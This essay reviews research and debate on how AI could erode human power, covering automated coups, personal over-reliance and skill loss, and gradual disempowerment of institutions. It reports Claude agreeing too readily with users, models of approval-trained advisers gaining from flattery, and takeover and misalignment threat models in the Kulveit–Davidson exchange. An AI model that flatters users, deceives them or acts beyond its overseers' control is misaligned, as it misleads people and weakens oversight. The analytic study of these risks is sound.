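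It is hard to tell whether drones will favor citizens or governments. Volunteers can assemble simple ones in a workshop, as Ukrainians have done since 2022, and a government might struggle to rule a population with many drone builders. But rebels would be at a disadvantage if the best drones depended on advanced chips and AI models that only a few companies supplied, particularly if those companies could disable them remotely.

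### Where the comparison with oil fails

Oil-producing countries often become more democratic when their production declines. Andersen and colleagues studied 36 countries in which production had fallen for at least a decade. Ten years after production peaked, 33 of them were more democratic. Some of that reflects a wider trend, but after allowing for the average trend among these oil producers, their democracy scores still rose by about 9 points out of 100 over 15 years. Government revenue fell, pro-democracy protests became more common and elections became more competitive.

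People living under an AI-funded autocracy could not expect its source of income to run out as oil does, because an automated economy could replace worn-out chips and build more power stations for its data centres. The state would also lack one reason oil states have to educate their people, which is to prepare for life after oil.

A ruler funded by oil still needs people for nearly everything except producing the oil. He has to trust his customs officers, tax collectors and bodyguards, any of whom might betray him. Teodoro Obiang, the president of Equatorial Guinea, served in his uncle's government before overthrowing him. If AI and robots took over these jobs, a ruler would have less to fear from his own staff but more from anyone who could change the software.

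The most hopeful difference is that AI may bring its largest profits to countries where people already vote. Americans or Germans would only need to keep the rights they have, while Omanis had to force concessions from a sultan. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the vote is valuable because it protects people in years when they can't threaten anyone.

In later work, Acemoglu and Robinson also explain why democracies collapse. Rich people are more likely to support a coup when they lose a lot under democracy and would lose little by overthrowing it. An income floor that took half of all capital income would give the owners of the machines a strong motive for a coup, and an automated army would reduce their losses from one.

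For now, anyone who attempts a coup in a rich democracy has to rely on people. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, he sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens blocked their way, many soldiers were slow to obey, and enough members got inside to vote against martial law within about three hours. Machines that followed the president's orders could have sealed the building before the members arrived.

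## Are people already handing their decisions to AI?

People can also give up control voluntarily, one decision at a time. Suppose a woman asks an AI system which flat to rent, what to write to her sister and which candidate to vote for. She asks each question by choice, and the answers may improve her life. After a few years, though, she might be unable to choose a flat without asking.

Delegation is useful when it gets a person what she wants and she can still check the result or take the task back. She loses a skill if she can no longer do the task well without help, and she loses autonomy if her beliefs, judgments or actions are no longer her own. Either loss can happen without the other. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, point out that someone who relies on GPS and can't navigate by the stars has lost a skill without losing power over her life. They also imagine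 a busy person who asks an AI to draft her public comment on a plan to clear a forest. If the draft misstates her position and she sends it, she has acted against her values, even though she could have written a good comment herself.

### How much people delegate

Asking AI for advice is already common among young people. Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68 per cent had asked AI for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but the survey doesn't show whether loneliness led them to AI or AI made them lonelier. About 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least three quarters of those who used AI as a companion also had one.

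These figures don't measure how often people asked or whether they did what the AI suggested. Nearly half of the young people in the United States, Britain and Canada had used AI no more than a few times in the past month. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) cites Pew figures showing that 10 per cent of American adults, and 20 per cent of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support or advice.

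Conversation records show more clearly how people use AI once they have opened it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that in the most common kind of conversation on one major assistant, about a third of the total, the user hands over a task and takes the result. This kind made up nearly half of a separate set of 574,740 student conversations.

AI agents go further by booking travel, making online payments and negotiating purchases for the user. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults, all of whom had used AI, about 45 tasks an agent might do for them. Participants were most willing to delegate communication and travel, and less willing to delegate professional work or tasks involving their physical or mental health. They wanted more automation if they trusted the agent or expected to save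 money, and less if they thought it would make their lives less fulfilling. In their written answers, many were happy for AI to do most of a task as long as they kept the final say.

Having the final say protects people only if they use it well. Wheeler and colleagues describe a trial in which an AI agent ran a small shop for a month, priced goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. They also cite experiments in which AI agents bargained with each other and consumers with weaker models systematically got worse deals. A shopper who approved such a deal would have no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

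Delegation can also expand what people can do. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers and found that 45 per cent described doing familiar work faster and 37 per cent described doing work that had previously been beyond them. The developers were judging their own progress, and some may have overestimated it. But a programmer who can now build something she couldn't build before has gained real freedom, even if she would need AI to build it again.

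### Distortion in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues provide the largest study of what delegation does to people's autonomy. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion:

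- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user hands moral judgments to the AI. A severe case might involve someone who trusts only Claude's view of right and wrong.
- **Action distortion:** the user lets the AI make decisions that depend on her values. In severe cases, people did this in many parts of their lives.

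Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion was the most common type, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases every day. The rates for the other two types were between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

Moderate cases were much more common, especially in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development. Software made up about 40 per cent of all conversations, which kept the overall rate low. If people used AI less for programming and more for relationship advice, the overall rate could rise even if Claude's behaviour stayed the same.

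In many of the troubling conversations, a user asked something like whether her partner was manipulative, Claude confidently judged someone it had never met, and the user accepted the judgment. Other users asked Claude to write complete romantic messages, including the emojis, and to tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. Claude agreed too readily with what users already believed more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did.

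These ratings measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what she did after closing the window. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and knows far more than the patient, so he could easily mislead her, but that doesn't mean he will. Similarly, a woman who asks Claude for a break-up message may send it word for word, rewrite it, or decide to stay.

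The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm in the conversations. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of them and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote and came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual cases of distorted value judgments, but someone who has adopted another's values may never notice. Most users who had come to believe in a conspiracy also expressed no regret. The true rates are therefore probably higher, though nobody knows by how much.

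The ratings are also imprecise. The AI's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale, one level can separate moderate from severe. The study covers only Claude, and other assistants may behave better or worse.

### More distortion, and higher ratings

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent.

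The cause of the rise is uncertain. Anthropic released new models shortly before the sharpest increase, but the rate rose over several months, and a new model would probably cause a sudden jump. A shift towards more personal topics can't explain all of the rise, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. Or perhaps Claude made fewer simple mistakes, so people stopped leaving feedback about them and personal conversations made up a larger share of the remaining feedback. In that case, the rise could largely reflect who chose to give ratings.

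Users gave a higher share of thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and to those in which they had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only where there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted or judged against their own values.

This matters because companies use people's preferences to train AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that too much training on human approval can make models deceive users, or flatter and agree with them regardless of the truth. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite over-dependence. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how often distortion occurred. So this training signal does not seem to push Claude strongly towards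 distortion, but it does little to prevent it.

### Accepting mistakes

Keeping the final say requires people to notice when the AI is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they had a more favourable view of AI.

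People who know the subject and care about the result are less likely to trust automated advice too much. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people trusted it too much and four in which they did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence of over-reliance was much weaker in studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs, which included all four studies that found none. The labelling experiment may therefore be a poor guide to how a surgeon treats advice about her patient, but it could be a better guide to how the office workers in Laine's scenario treat the AI decisions they approve.

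### Losing skills, or never learning them

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from a 2025 study in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. It covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

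If AI caused that fall, it harmed patients within months. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so the fall may have another cause. The centres performed many more colonoscopies after introducing AI, and tired or hurried doctors might miss more. The result justifies a randomised trial, but it does not establish that the doctors had lost their skill.

Randomised trials can separate the effect of AI from other changes, though most are short. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants a chatbot for 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. Those who had used the chatbot solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked alone throughout. Part of that gap was probably an artefact, because the researchers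 excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with the chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers.

A second experiment fixed this by testing participants beforehand, and the gap shrank. People with the chatbot solved 71 per cent of the final problems, against 77 per cent for people without it. Most people with the chatbot said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without a chatbot. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in learning.

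The participants had probably missed some practice, or tried less hard because they were annoyed to lose the chatbot and their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right. Fifteen minutes is too short to forget fractions, so the experiment is better evidence about effort than about lasting ability.

Longer trials have found both harm and benefit. Fan describes a trial of about 1,000 secondary school pupils in which Bastani and colleagues gave some of them GPT-4 for mathematics practice. GPT-4 raised those pupils' practice scores by 48 per cent, but they then scored 17 per cent lower than other pupils in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127 per cent, with no detectable harm to exam scores. In another trial, Barcaui found that students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower in a surprise test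 45 days later.

Programmers can have the same problem when they learn something new. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial in which Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later test taken without it, and had not finished significantly faster. The lowest scorers had delegated the work to the AI.

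Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a supervised trial with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 61 per cent of those without access. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain things, while people who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they had to work without it.

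The trials are stronger evidence that AI can keep people from learning a skill than that it makes them lose one they already have. Over a few decades, either could lead to the enfeeblement of society that Russell feared. A hospital whose older endoscopists kept their skills could still run out of people who can work without AI if the younger ones never learned how.

It is too early to conclude that this is already happening to whole populations. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary school students over 30 months, which estimated that AI raised their homework marks but lowered their closed-book exam marks. However, the students were not randomly assigned to use AI. Fan concludes that the trials are too small and specific to support a claim about society in either direction, while the companies that have records of millions of conversations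 don't test what their users can do alone.

### Measuring what an adviser costs

A helpful adviser can make someone better off and more vulnerable at the same time. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proposes a way to measure both. His disempowerment index is what a person could have secured alone minus what she can expect to get with the adviser, so a positive number means the adviser has left her worse off. To measure her vulnerability, he separately calculates what she could still guarantee herself if the adviser gave the worst possible advice and she followed it as often as before.

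Suppose Marta has an AI adviser to help her save on household bills. In months when she ignores it and looks for cheaper deals herself, she saves 60 euros. In months when she follows it, she saves 90 euros if the adviser is good, but nothing if it is corrupt and sends her to companies that pay it commission.

| Adviser | How often she follows it | Expected saving | Index | Guaranteed saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
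| Good | Half the time | 75 | −15 | 30 |
| Good | Nine times in ten | 87 | −27 | 6 |
| Suggests what she would have done anyway | Half the time | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Corrupt | Half the time | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Corrupt | Nine times in ten | 6 | 54 | 6 |

As Marta follows the good adviser more often, it helps her more, so the index falls from −15 to −27. But the saving she can guarantee falls from 30 euros to 6, because she would lose nearly everything if the adviser became corrupt. Oberman bases this guarantee on Pettit's idea of non-domination. A survey of Marta's satisfaction would reflect her higher savings but not the fall in what she can guarantee.

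The index also counts lasting damage. If corrupt advice last year tied Marta to a contract that costs her an extra 20 euros a month, she can now save only 40 euros on her own. Her index would be 20 even if she never listened to the adviser again.

Oberman then works out when an adviser trained to earn approval would benefit from making people rely on it. Suppose a flattering message is slightly less useful than a plain answer and earns the adviser 0.1 fewer points of approval. It also makes the user slightly more reliant, which earns an extra 0.01 points in every later exchange, with each exchange counting 5 per cent less than the one before. The extra approval adds up to 0.097 points after 14 more exchanges and 0.102 after 15. Flattery therefore lowers the adviser's total approval in a conversation of 15 exchanges but raises it in one of 16. An assistant that remembers its users for years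 would gain much more from flattery.

This result is about an idealised adviser and doesn't show that any existing assistant behaves this way. People in the model are also more passive than real people. How often Marta follows the adviser depends on how much the adviser encourages her to rely on it, and not on how good the advice is. A real person in her position would probably notice that her bills had gone up and stop following the advice.

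She could do that only if she still knew how to compare deals. Oberman assumes that people's abilities stay the same, but acknowledges that in reality they would fade with disuse. If Marta could save only 20 euros on her own after five years of relying on the adviser, the amount guaranteed to her nine times in ten would be 2 euros instead of 6. She would be less secure because she had lost skill, even though the adviser had done nothing wrong.

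### When delegation becomes dependence

To find out whether useful delegation has led people to lose skills, researchers would have to test them without AI after months of use and compare them with similar people who never had it. Scores achieved with AI are a poor substitute. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's logic puzzle scores with AI overstated how well they later did without it. A second test after a few weeks of practice would show whether the skill was lost or only rusty.

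Losing a skill threatens a person's autonomy when she needs that skill to judge advice or to act on her own values. Most people can lose the ability to do long division without much harm, but someone who can no longer tell a good argument from a bad one can't tell when to stop trusting her adviser.

Researchers could test for this directly by asking parents what matters most to them in a school, then randomly giving them assistants with different leanings, one favouring exam results and another favouring short journeys. If parents with the same priorities chose different schools depending on their assistant, they would have lost some autonomy, however pleased they were with the choice. Parents whose choices still followed their own priorities would have kept their autonomy, even if they could no longer read a league table unaided. The experiment could also detect a loss of autonomy in people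 who had kept their skills, such as those who send ready-made messages they could easily have written themselves.

Dependence would also show in what people do when their assistant gets worse or more expensive. Users can currently switch between several assistants, and most managed without one a few years ago. A few already seem unable to do without one. Sharma and colleagues found users who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and who were distressed at the thought of reaching their message limit. If ordinary users kept using an assistant after it clearly began to serve them badly, because they no longer trusted themselves to decide without it, their delegation would have become dependence.

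## Could people lose control without anyone seizing it?

An organisation can come to depend on AI much as a person can, but most of the people affected by its decisions are outside it and never agreed to that dependence. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a process in which this happens to companies, media and governments at the same time.

### The argument, claim by claim

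Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. They mean that these systems, whether or not they are just, broadly produce what people want. For instance, shops mostly stock food that people like.

Their second claim is that people keep things this way by voting, complaining and choosing what to buy. Doing the work also gives people influence, though they may never think about it. A newspaper needs reporters and a benefits office needs clerks, and any of them may object, leak a document or quietly bend a cruel rule.

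The third claim is that AI would weaken both kinds of influence. If a machine does the clerk's job, nobody has to keep her happy. Votes and purchases also have less influence once people have no wages to spend or pay tax on.

Fourth, some rewards already encourage behaviour that is bad for people, and AI would be better than people at pursuing them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, gave the example of short online videos in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Makers know that viewers regret the time they spend on these videos, but anyone who makes something longer and more useful loses views. Giving every maker a perfectly obedient AI would not change what the market rewards.

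The fifth claim is that the economy, culture and the state affect one another. Companies use money to influence laws, laws affect which companies make money, and the media affect what customers and voters want. People who are weak in one area can often make up for it through another, as nineteenth-century factory workers did when they won shorter hours through Parliament. That becomes much harder if they are losing influence in all three. The last claim is that this could end in absolute disempowerment.

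Competition drives the process. Duvenaud expects that once machines perform surgery better than people do, putting a human in charge will seem as reckless as letting a child operate. Surgeons who accepted low pay might still lose their jobs, because someone would have to supervise them, wait for them and correct their mistakes. For similar reasons, few firms would want to hire twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it. Even if everyone in a country wanted human surgeons to keep working, each patient might still choose the machine. Sharma and colleagues expect that people working with AI will first outcompete people working alone, so AI could start to change the values expressed in people's work well before it replaces them.

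The claim about culture is the least familiar, and Duvenaud credits it mainly to Kulveit. In the past, a society whose beliefs stopped its members from farming, fighting or having children would shrink or be conquered. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting violence and sex. A crusade and the Inquisition were also major causes of their disappearance. An automated economy would keep running whatever people believed, so ideas that harmed them could spread without making the country poorer. AI systems would also produce much of what people read and watch, and might develop norms among themselves that people had no part in.

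Duvenaud worries about how people would spend their time if their only income came from the state. The main way for people to get richer would be to campaign for bigger payments to their own group. He thinks many people would become full-time activists, politics would become less stable, and governments would look for ways to keep citizens out of political decisions.

### A ministry that can no longer check

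Suppose a social affairs ministry writes the rules for the income floor that Marta lives on. It has 40 experienced officials, who produce 12 sets of rules a year. In the first year, the minister buys an AI adviser, which estimates what each rule will cost and finds clauses that contradict each other. The rules improve. The officials still write them and sometimes ignore the adviser because they know something it missed.

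By the third year, the AI is writing the drafts. A set of rules that took a team six weeks is now ready in an afternoon. The ministry needs this speed because landlords and employers use their own AI to find loopholes within days, so it issues 300 sets of rules a year instead of 12. To check one properly, officials have to rebuild the cost estimate and read the case law, which takes 20 weeks of one person's time. Forty officials working 44 weeks a year can check 88 drafts, or 29 per cent of the total. They sensibly choose the ones that seem most important.

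By the eighth year, 30 of the officials have retired or moved on. The finance ministry has refused to pay for replacements because the AI does the drafting. The remaining ten can check 22 drafts a year, about 7 per cent of the total. A second AI reviews the others, and officials read its summaries.

That spring, the minister receives a draft that would cut Marta's payment if she moved to another region. The minister thinks this is unfair and refuses to sign, so the old rules stay in force, with a loophole that costs millions a week. She asks for a new draft and gets one within minutes, but nobody in the building can tell her whether it does what she asked or makes the same cut in a different way.

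The minister's authority over the rules became nominal once she could no longer get something she preferred by refusing a draft. She still signs the drafts as she did in the first year, and no law has changed. The drafts may even be excellent, in which case Marta benefits from an arrangement in which her elected minister is a figurehead.

The minister can still set goals whose results people can measure for themselves. If she orders the AI to reduce child poverty, and an independent statistics office sends people to visit families, she will find out whether it worked. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, a single measure of influence does not show which decisions people can still contest. In the ministry, people could contest the child poverty rate but not the rule about moving.

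Some years earlier, people outside the ministry might have corrected it. A tenants' association would have objected to the draft, a reporter would have phoned an official, and a union would have threatened trouble. But the association now has an AI write its submissions, and the ministry has another AI summarise them. The newspaper has few reporters, and the official they would have phoned has retired. The union has few working members. Each of these changes had its own cause, but together they leave the minister with nobody to tell her what she has missed. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as influence weakening in several systems at once.

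### Short-sighted policy

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to explain why a ministry might fail to keep its experts even when keeping them would be sensible. The explanation is policy myopia, the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect dangers that nobody can see yet. Sahoo thinks this is the main way governments would lose control to AI, although people usually treat it as a fault that better management could fix.

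His explanation has three steps. First, AI systems that select news to hold people's attention make emotional, short-term issues seem more urgent than slow ones. Governments then move money and analysts to the latest crisis, and the experts who worked on long-term problems leave because nobody lets them finish anything. Finally, the AI keeps the aims officials originally gave it after people's values have changed, because nobody is left who could rewrite them. For example, Marta's ministry might still be applying a 2026 definition of a family in 2050.

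Sahoo turns this into an equation for a government's capacity to contest what AI recommends:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − δD − α)

D is the share of decisions that officials delegate to AI, δ is the yearly loss of capacity from delegating, and α is a further loss only if the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. A ministry that delegated everything would lose 17 per cent of its capacity every year, leaving it with less than half after four years and about 6 per cent after fifteen. He puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years, though it could be anywhere from 8 to 50 years, depending on the rates of loss.

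These dates deserve little weight. Sahoo presents the point of no return as a robust finding because it appears whatever rates he chooses, but the equation doesn't allow capacity to grow. Training fifty new experts would therefore not increase a ministry's capacity in the model. The rate at which unused skills fade is also based partly on a paper called *No Temporal Decay in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, which is a questionable source for that rate.

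Sahoo also tests the idea against the American federal budget. By his classification, spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, and did not recover when the economy did. He says these sums were about 86 and 52 per cent of federal spending, which can't be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. If the dollar figures are sound, they suggest that a crisis can do lasting damage to long-term planning. But they provide little evidence about delegation to AI, because nearly all of this happened before governments used AI much.

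The mechanism is still plausible without the numbers, and Sahoo lists signs that it is operating. Experts in long-term planning would leave their jobs sooner, agencies would become unable to coordinate without AI, and officials would challenge its recommendations less often. The last sign is ambiguous, because officials would also object less if the recommendations got better. A ministry could tell which was happening by planting errors in some of the AI's recommendations and counting how many its officials caught.

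He also warns that a formal right to object can make matters worse. If Marta can file a complaint, but an AI reviews such complaints and rejects almost all of them, the procedure may falsely reassure the public that somebody is checking.

### Would the people in charge allow it?

Tom Davidson, who has also studied how small groups could use AI to stage coups, doubts that everyone could lose control in this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions of the story require either misaligned AI, which pursues something other than what its users want, or some people gaining great power over the rest. He guesses that a future in which AI is aligned and all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

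On the state, Davidson asks readers to picture the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies. They want to keep their power. If their AI is aligned, they can ask it where current policies lead, and it will tell them truthfully if they are about to lose control. The group is small, its members deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements and check that everyone complies. He finds it hard to see what would force them to give up everything they have.

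He accepts that AI may produce most of the culture people read and watch, but argues that people would still be the customers, which assumes that they still have most of the money. If someone's AI companion wasted her life, others would see how badly she was doing and imitate people who had chosen better and were doing well.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might carry out their wishes better than they could. He might say that the minister lost control only if the drafts stopped serving her aims. That is a fair point about the minister, but it doesn't help Marta much. She would have no way to find out if the drafts stopped serving her own aims, and on the non-domination view that is already a loss of freedom.

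He gives two reasons not to worry about the problem yet. First, it would develop slowly, so people could study it and respond with better tools than they have now. Second, AI that was only slightly misaligned would probably not stay that way, because millions of copies could work on alignment for years. They would either solve it or turn out to be so badly misaligned that the danger was an ordinary AI takeover.

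### What Kulveit, Krueger and Duvenaud replied

Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Replying under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit says his argument holds even if AI does what its developers want and settles conflicts between their wishes reasonably well. It would fail only if "aligned" meant something far more ambitious, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

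Kulveit also thinks Davidson overestimates how much control the people at the top have. He argues that a large state or company already has interests of its own, which its nominal head often ends up serving. He expects a government's AI to be loyal to the institution rather than its leaders, who would end up approving whatever the AI produced. An AI that obeyed the president personally would make the country a dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would neglect the state's official duty to protect its people.

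The minister's situation suggests an answer to the first question. She did notice, and she could have changed the instructions, but she couldn't have told what difference a change made. That answer holds only if she had no AI she could trust to explain the drafts truthfully. If she had one, Davidson would be right about her.

Kulveit objects that customers' preferences come from their culture, so whoever produces most of the culture shapes demand as well as supply. He gives the example of people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous social media accounts. He thinks they influence Elon Musk's views, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson replies that people would own the AI that produced the culture. But a company that owned such AI would presumably use it to attract attention, as companies do now.

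David Krueger, another co-author, thinks leaders might give up power knowingly. A ruler could accept a bargain that made him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI would do as it pleased. Others would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Krueger also expects safe AI to be much less capable than unsafe AI. If so, people could know how to build aligned systems and still not use them, because anyone who did would fall behind. Davidson counts this as misalignment, so he partly agrees with Krueger about what could happen, though they use different terms for it.

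On truthful advisers, a reply on the paper's behalf notes that political leaders today often appoint bad ones even when better people are available. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that good advice was the biggest reason for hope, but that it might not be enough. In 1914, many people saw war coming and could not stop it. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI fully loyal to them, since it could organise very effective protests. Officials would have the full version, and everyone else a limited one.

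Davidson then made the best case he could for the view he was criticising. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete for customers. People come to prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, so companies stop offering AI that gives warnings about the future. Leaders don't coordinate, because there are hundreds of them, they expect to live comfortably whatever happens, and no country will let another inspect its AI closely enough to trust it. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. AI would have to be truthful about anything customers could check, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects.

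The dispute matters less for managed dependency than for human extinction. Davidson readily accepts that most people could lose power through markets and competition while owners and officials kept theirs, without anyone setting out to seize it. A person living on a guaranteed income would be about as powerless under a small human elite as under no human control. Her prospects might be slightly better under the elite, who could be shamed or voted out, or slightly worse if they enjoyed ruling her.

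Duvenaud himself expects people's influence to weaken for some time, until machines do much of the army's work, and then a coup or something like one. In that case somebody would seize power, and people's earlier loss of influence would have made it easy.

### Resistance from everyone else

Davidson relies on leaders to stop the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues give the rest of the population no active role. Every feedback loop in their account makes matters worse. But people who see their jobs disappearing form movements, vote for new parties and go on strike. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood's writers struck in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI.

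Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers might reduce the harm to them, while China's government could order a slowdown in AI. He thinks society could split into people who depend on the AI industry for their living and people displaced by it, with serious conflict between them long before anyone became passive.

He is right that the original paper says too little about opposition. But his historical cases are less encouraging than he needs, because the Luddites lost. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The screenwriters did win limits on AI, partly because the studios could not yet make films without them. Their success fits the view that people have influence while others need their work. Resistance would be most effective before replacement had gone far, but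 a guaranteed income might keep people content during those years.

### What the decline of kings shows

Kulveit answers Davidson's point about leaders with the example of the British monarchy. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, as they did in the thirteenth century. The king then had a large say in what the taxes were and could spend the money, but today he has almost no control over either. Formal power can therefore survive for centuries after real power has gone. Duvenaud adds, in a remark quoted by Robert Wiblin, that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but still missed out on most of the new wealth.

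A reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Parliamentarians beheaded Charles I after a civil war, James II lost his throne in 1688, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Later monarchs gave way peacefully, the reader argued, because they knew what had happened to the others. By this analogy, AI would take over violently in a few countries, and the rest would surrender. Another reader thought medieval kings were never as powerful as they claimed, since they ruled only as long as the great landowners tolerated them.

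British history gives some support to both sides. Violence decided the struggles of the seventeenth century. But in 1834, William IV dismissed his prime minister, Lord Melbourne, and appointed Robert Peel. Voters did not give Peel a majority, and Melbourne returned to office about five months later. The king had used a power that everyone agreed he had, but he could not keep his chosen prime minister in office. His position resembled that of the minister who refused to sign the draft. No later British monarch has dismissed a government.

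The comparison supports Kulveit's claim that people can keep their legal authority but lose their actual power. It gives less support to the idea that everyone could lose power, because other people took the power the kings lost, and most of them wanted it. If AI follows the same pattern, power is more likely to pass to a smaller group of humans, as Davidson expects.

The first reader also suggested that AI could persuade people to give up power if it wrote everything they enjoyed. Many of the best writers of the eighteenth century were commoners, and they sometimes persuaded the aristocrats who enjoyed their work to give up power. But the French court put up with Voltaire's opinions because nobody on its own side was as funny. With AI, a group that paid for only 1 per cent of the content might still make it as entertaining as the rest, and readers could choose the side they preferred.

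### Do institutions serve people now?

Some critics argue that governments and companies already ignore most people, so AI can't take away influence they don't have. They most often cite a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002. Gilens and Page found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no separate effect on government policy once they accounted for the wishes of the rich and of organised interest groups.

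That finding is weaker than it sounds. Later analysis of the same data showed that majorities of middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time. Average citizens therefore often got what they wanted, though perhaps because richer people wanted it too.

Critics also doubt that people start out able to notice and correct mistakes. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of Americans at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023, and chatbots contributed little to that rise. If the public is already losing its ability to follow what governments do, models that assume institutions are healthy at the start will predict too slow a decline.

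Duvenaud concedes much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that human control over states was "already very weak". His concession makes the argument more worrying, because if votes do little to protect people, their protection has come mostly from being needed, and automation would remove that. But it also makes the argument harder to test, since a government that ignored its citizens in 2035 might have ignored them in 2005 too.

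### What would count against the argument

The argument relies heavily on the premise that institutions treat people well because they need them. Good treatment of people whom institutions don't need would count against this premise, especially if those people also lack political influence. Since the 1970s, many rich countries have greatly improved the care of people with severe intellectual disabilities, few of whom work or vote. But their parents do both, and they campaigned hard for the changes. A clearer test would be whether such care survived budget cuts in places where families had stopped campaigning.

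The argument also assumes that those who keep people in charge lose out to competitors. Commercial aviation is a partial counterexample. Autopilots fly most of a typical journey, but regulators require two pilots on large passenger jets, so no airline can undercut the others by removing one. The assumption would look wrong if hospitals, banks and ministries kept real human control under similar rules for a decade and countries with such rules did not fall behind. It seems strongest for rival armies, which have no common regulator.

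A third premise is that losses in one area spread to the others. Jedlička's objection applies most directly to this premise. If people who lost their jobs to AI became more active in politics and won laws that gave them lasting influence, the state would be correcting the economy. A single law against AI would not be enough, because people would need to keep their influence after they stopped working.

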